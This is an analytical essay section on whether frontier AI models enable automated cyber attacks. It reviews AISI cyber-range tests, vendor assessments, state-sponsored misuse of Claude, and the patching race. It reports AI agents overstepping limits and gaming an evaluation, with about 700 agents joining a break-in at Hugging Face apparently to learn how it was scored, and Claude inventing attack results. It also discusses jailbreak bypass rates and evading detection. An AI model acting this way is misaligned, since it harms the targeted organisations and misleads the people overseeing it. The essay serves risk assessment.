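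## What the findings imply for automated cyber attacks

The forecast about cyber attacks is easier to test than the one about the speed of Anthropic's research. Outsiders can't easily measure that speed, but they can point an agent at a computer network and see whether it gets in. The cyber attack forecast also depends less on the studies of programmers, because OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns what a model can do without a person. Those studies are still useful because they identify the obstacles that limit AI in software teams, and an attacker faces only some of them.

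### What an attacker can skip

A software team may have to maintain its code for years, while an attacker can discard a program once it has worked. The attacker doesn't need to keep the program readable, and no colleague has to approve it, so no review queue builds up.

| | Software team | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the code | Often years | Often a single use |
| Approval | Usually a colleague's review | None needed |
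| Sign of success | Tests, then the judgement of users | Often immediate |
| Cost of a failed attempt | A person's time to check and repair it | Little, unless somebody notices |
| Knowledge of the system | Maintainers know it well | Usually an outsider's |
| Opposition | None | Defenders who may respond |

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks attackers have an advantage because they get a clear sign when they succeed. Automated tools work well when success is easy to check, and defenders often can't tell whether a measure has worked. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, breaking into a network is checkable work, the kind at which AI improves fastest.

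Failed attempts also waste less of an attacker's time. In the earlier example, an agent that failed half the time saved the maintainer little time, because a person had to check every result. If an attacker's agent costs $200 per target and gets into 2% of them, each success costs $10,000 on average, and nobody has to study the 49 failures that go with it.

The calculation changes if somebody is watching the network. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and a probability *d* of alerting a defender, who then shuts the agent out. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the agent can try again. The agent's chance of getting in before it is shut out is *p* ÷ (*p* + *d*). If *p* is 10% and nobody is watching, a persistent agent eventually gets in. If *d* is also 10%, its chance is 50%, and if *d* is 40%, its chance is 20%. Being shut out matters more to a spy who wants one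 particular ministry's files than to a criminal who can move on to another victim.

It is less clear whether unfamiliar systems limit AI's usefulness. The maintainers in METR's study took longer with AI partly because they knew things about their projects that the AI didn't. An attacker usually doesn't know the target system, so AI should be more useful to an attacker than it was to them. But defenders know the system, as the maintainers did, and an agent that misreads an undocumented network may reveal its presence.

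### From three successes in ten to every completed run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

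A small gain in reliability can produce a jump of that size. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, it would finish 30% of the time with a 96.3% success rate per step, and 60% of the time with a 98.4% rate. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry, but the example shows how complete attacks can become much more common without a large change in skill.

Those early ranges contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate weak path. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

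| Range | Model | Complete successes | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
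| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Even at that rate, each success would cost only a few hundred dollars. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's important caveats about the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

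The simulated company also differed from real ones in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. It had no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on for much of their security. But it also had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that often make a company easier to attack. AISI thinks that larger budgets, better tools or a person steering the agent could improve the results. The tests are strong evidence that a model can take over a fairly well-built network by itself when nobody responds, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform against active defenders.

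*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, gives a more mixed picture. Its challenges include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% in each group. Neither model solved any in the top category, called Elite. On a separate test of complete attacks, from planning to recovery from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower exercises at least once. Some of these involved avoiding detection, but solving an exercise once doesn't show that a model can do so reliably.

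AISI did not measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker, so its tests give no speed-up factor comparable to those for programmers. A trial could measure this speed-up by randomly assigning security professionals to try to break into the same network with or without AI. The result would be most useful for predicting attacks in which people still direct the AI agents.

### Time horizons on cyber tasks

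AISI also estimates time horizons for shorter security exercises, using an 80% success rate where METR usually uses 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, so models' security and software skills seem to have improved at about the same rate.

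Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI's example of an earlier model, was released in September 2025 and had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At the February rate, the horizon would take about 26 months, or 5.5 doublings, to reach 12 hours, the length of the longest exercise. Mythos Preview appeared little more than six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six exercises of eight hours or more on every attempt.

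Six exercises are too few to support a new doubling time, and AISI said it was unclear whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Human experts had timed only a little over a third of the exercises, and the other lengths are estimates. The method understates what the models can do, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI set the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit, and cost only $168.

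### Exploiting a flaw and finding one

An attacker who wants to use a new flaw must first find it and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on each skill and reached different conclusions about the two.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks.

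The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had just offered selected organizations up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and people who search much harder will find more even with the same tools. The start-up AISLE also reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

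The cURL project is a useful test because people had already checked its code thoroughly, including with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in cURL and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

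Fewer false alarms can still help a lot in practice. Bad reports had already overwhelmed the people at cURL who check them. A model that can build an exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real before anyone has to read a report about it. So in security, AI can do some of the checking that slows people down in ordinary software work.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Taken literally, that is a speed-up of more than 17 times. But this is the company's own estimate, with no comparison group, and it probably measures the gain on new tasks, which can be much larger than the gain in value.

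### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions per target. If people still had to do the remaining 10% to 20%, then by Amdahl's law each operator could handle at most 5 to 10 times as many targets as without AI.

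Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers, so outsiders could not check how much the AI had done. The group had also relied heavily on existing tools that automate parts of an attack. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, including passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its claims, much as a maintainer has to check an agent's code. An attack's success is easy to verify only when the agent reports it honestly or a separate program can confirm it.

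The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed cyber risk mostly hypothetically in 2025, but described real, partly automated attacks by states in 2026.

Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. These cases show that agents can succeed outside simulations, but they are a poor guide to how often agents would succeed against well-defended targets, because nobody has published a count of the real systems that agents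 tried and failed to enter.

For several months, criminals seemed slow to take up the new capability. In September software makers were issuing patches (corrections to their programs) at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September, as attackers combined freely available agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

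The NCSC gave no figures, and organizations may have reported more incidents because they were looking for signs of AI. Its description of the attacks is more informative. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they exploited only familiar weaknesses, and basic security measures could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The attacks were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. So far, the field evidence better supports a forecast of more attacks on weak targets than a forecast of new kinds of attack on strong ones.

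### Finding, fixing and installing

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials scanned the government's public code with the newest models. Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) reports similar work on connected devices. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it.

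Suppose a software maker and an attacker start looking for the same flaw on the same day. The maker takes 20 days to find it and 5 to write a patch, and its customers take 25 to install the patch. The attacker takes 20 days to find the flaw and 10 to build an exploit. AI then makes everything except installation ten times as fast for both sides:

| | Days until customers are safe | Days until the attacker is ready | Days of exposure |
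|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| With AI | 27.5 | 3 | 24.5 |
| With AI, and installation in 3 days | 5.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The defenders finish almost twice as fast with AI, yet their customers are exposed for longer than before. Installing the fix faster helps far more than finding or fixing the flaw even sooner. A head start could also protect the customers in the second row, provided defenders got the model at least 24.5 days before attackers did.

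Installing patches is hard to speed up because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Chismon gives the example of a patch that cuts off remote staff. He argues that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, because the possible harm is so large and success is so hard to measure. The NCSC now wants organizations to patch within hours and expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Operators of power stations and factories often can't patch even within three days, so Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* advises them to focus on reducing exposure.

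Two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, tested this process in October 2026. Researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21 (The Next Web, October 2026, "PHP rushes out emergency patches..."). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act faster than website owners. Some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, December 2026, "PHP2Shell postmortem").

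By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's "PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive" (October 2026). Quick patching and temporary shutdowns may have prevented it, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Five days is also too short to rule out unnoticed break-ins. Still, the case is evidence against the assumption that mass attacks follow within hours once a serious flaw and capable AI both exist.

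Faster attacks also increase the work that follows a break-in. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks that security teams will have to reorganize to handle this work. If defenders can't investigate alerts as quickly as agents trigger them, even noisy attacks may go unanswered, which would lower *d* in the formula above even if attackers became no stealthier.

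### What still separates the tests from large-scale attacks

OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", and AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. But a model can meet the criteria for that rating in two ways. One is to succeed against many well-defended real systems, which repeated break-ins to a single simulated network can't establish. The other is to plan a new kind of attack from a general goal. Zero Energy is more relevant to this second criterion, although AISI set a narrow goal.

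Attackers also need access to such a model without its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its restrictions on cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts on Astra were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time, but a whole attack needs many answers, and repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice the account. Strict refusals also hinder defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had refused requests from many of them.

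Restrictions at one company delay attackers only until they can get a similar model elsewhere. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to match it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned that estimate a month later, although OpenAI also restricted access. Open models are a bigger concern because anyone who has downloaded one can try to remove its safeguards, and the NCSC says attackers already use open models.

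Running many attacks at once adds difficulties that a test on one network leaves out. Organizations differ in their software and defences, so a method that works on one may fail on the next. When thousands share a flaw, the first few break-ins can alert the rest. Criminals also have to turn access into money, which AISI's tests did not require. This may involve negotiating with victims and moving payments.

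AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would test the most important missing condition. If an agent succeeded there as reliably as on Zero Energy, that would greatly strengthen the case that automated attacks can threaten well-run organizations. Failure would be weaker evidence that organizations are safe, because many have nobody watching their networks at night.

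The official forecasts depend less on that result than one might expect. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. A person directing agents against an old, exposed control system would fulfil that prediction, even if no agent could yet get past an alert defender.
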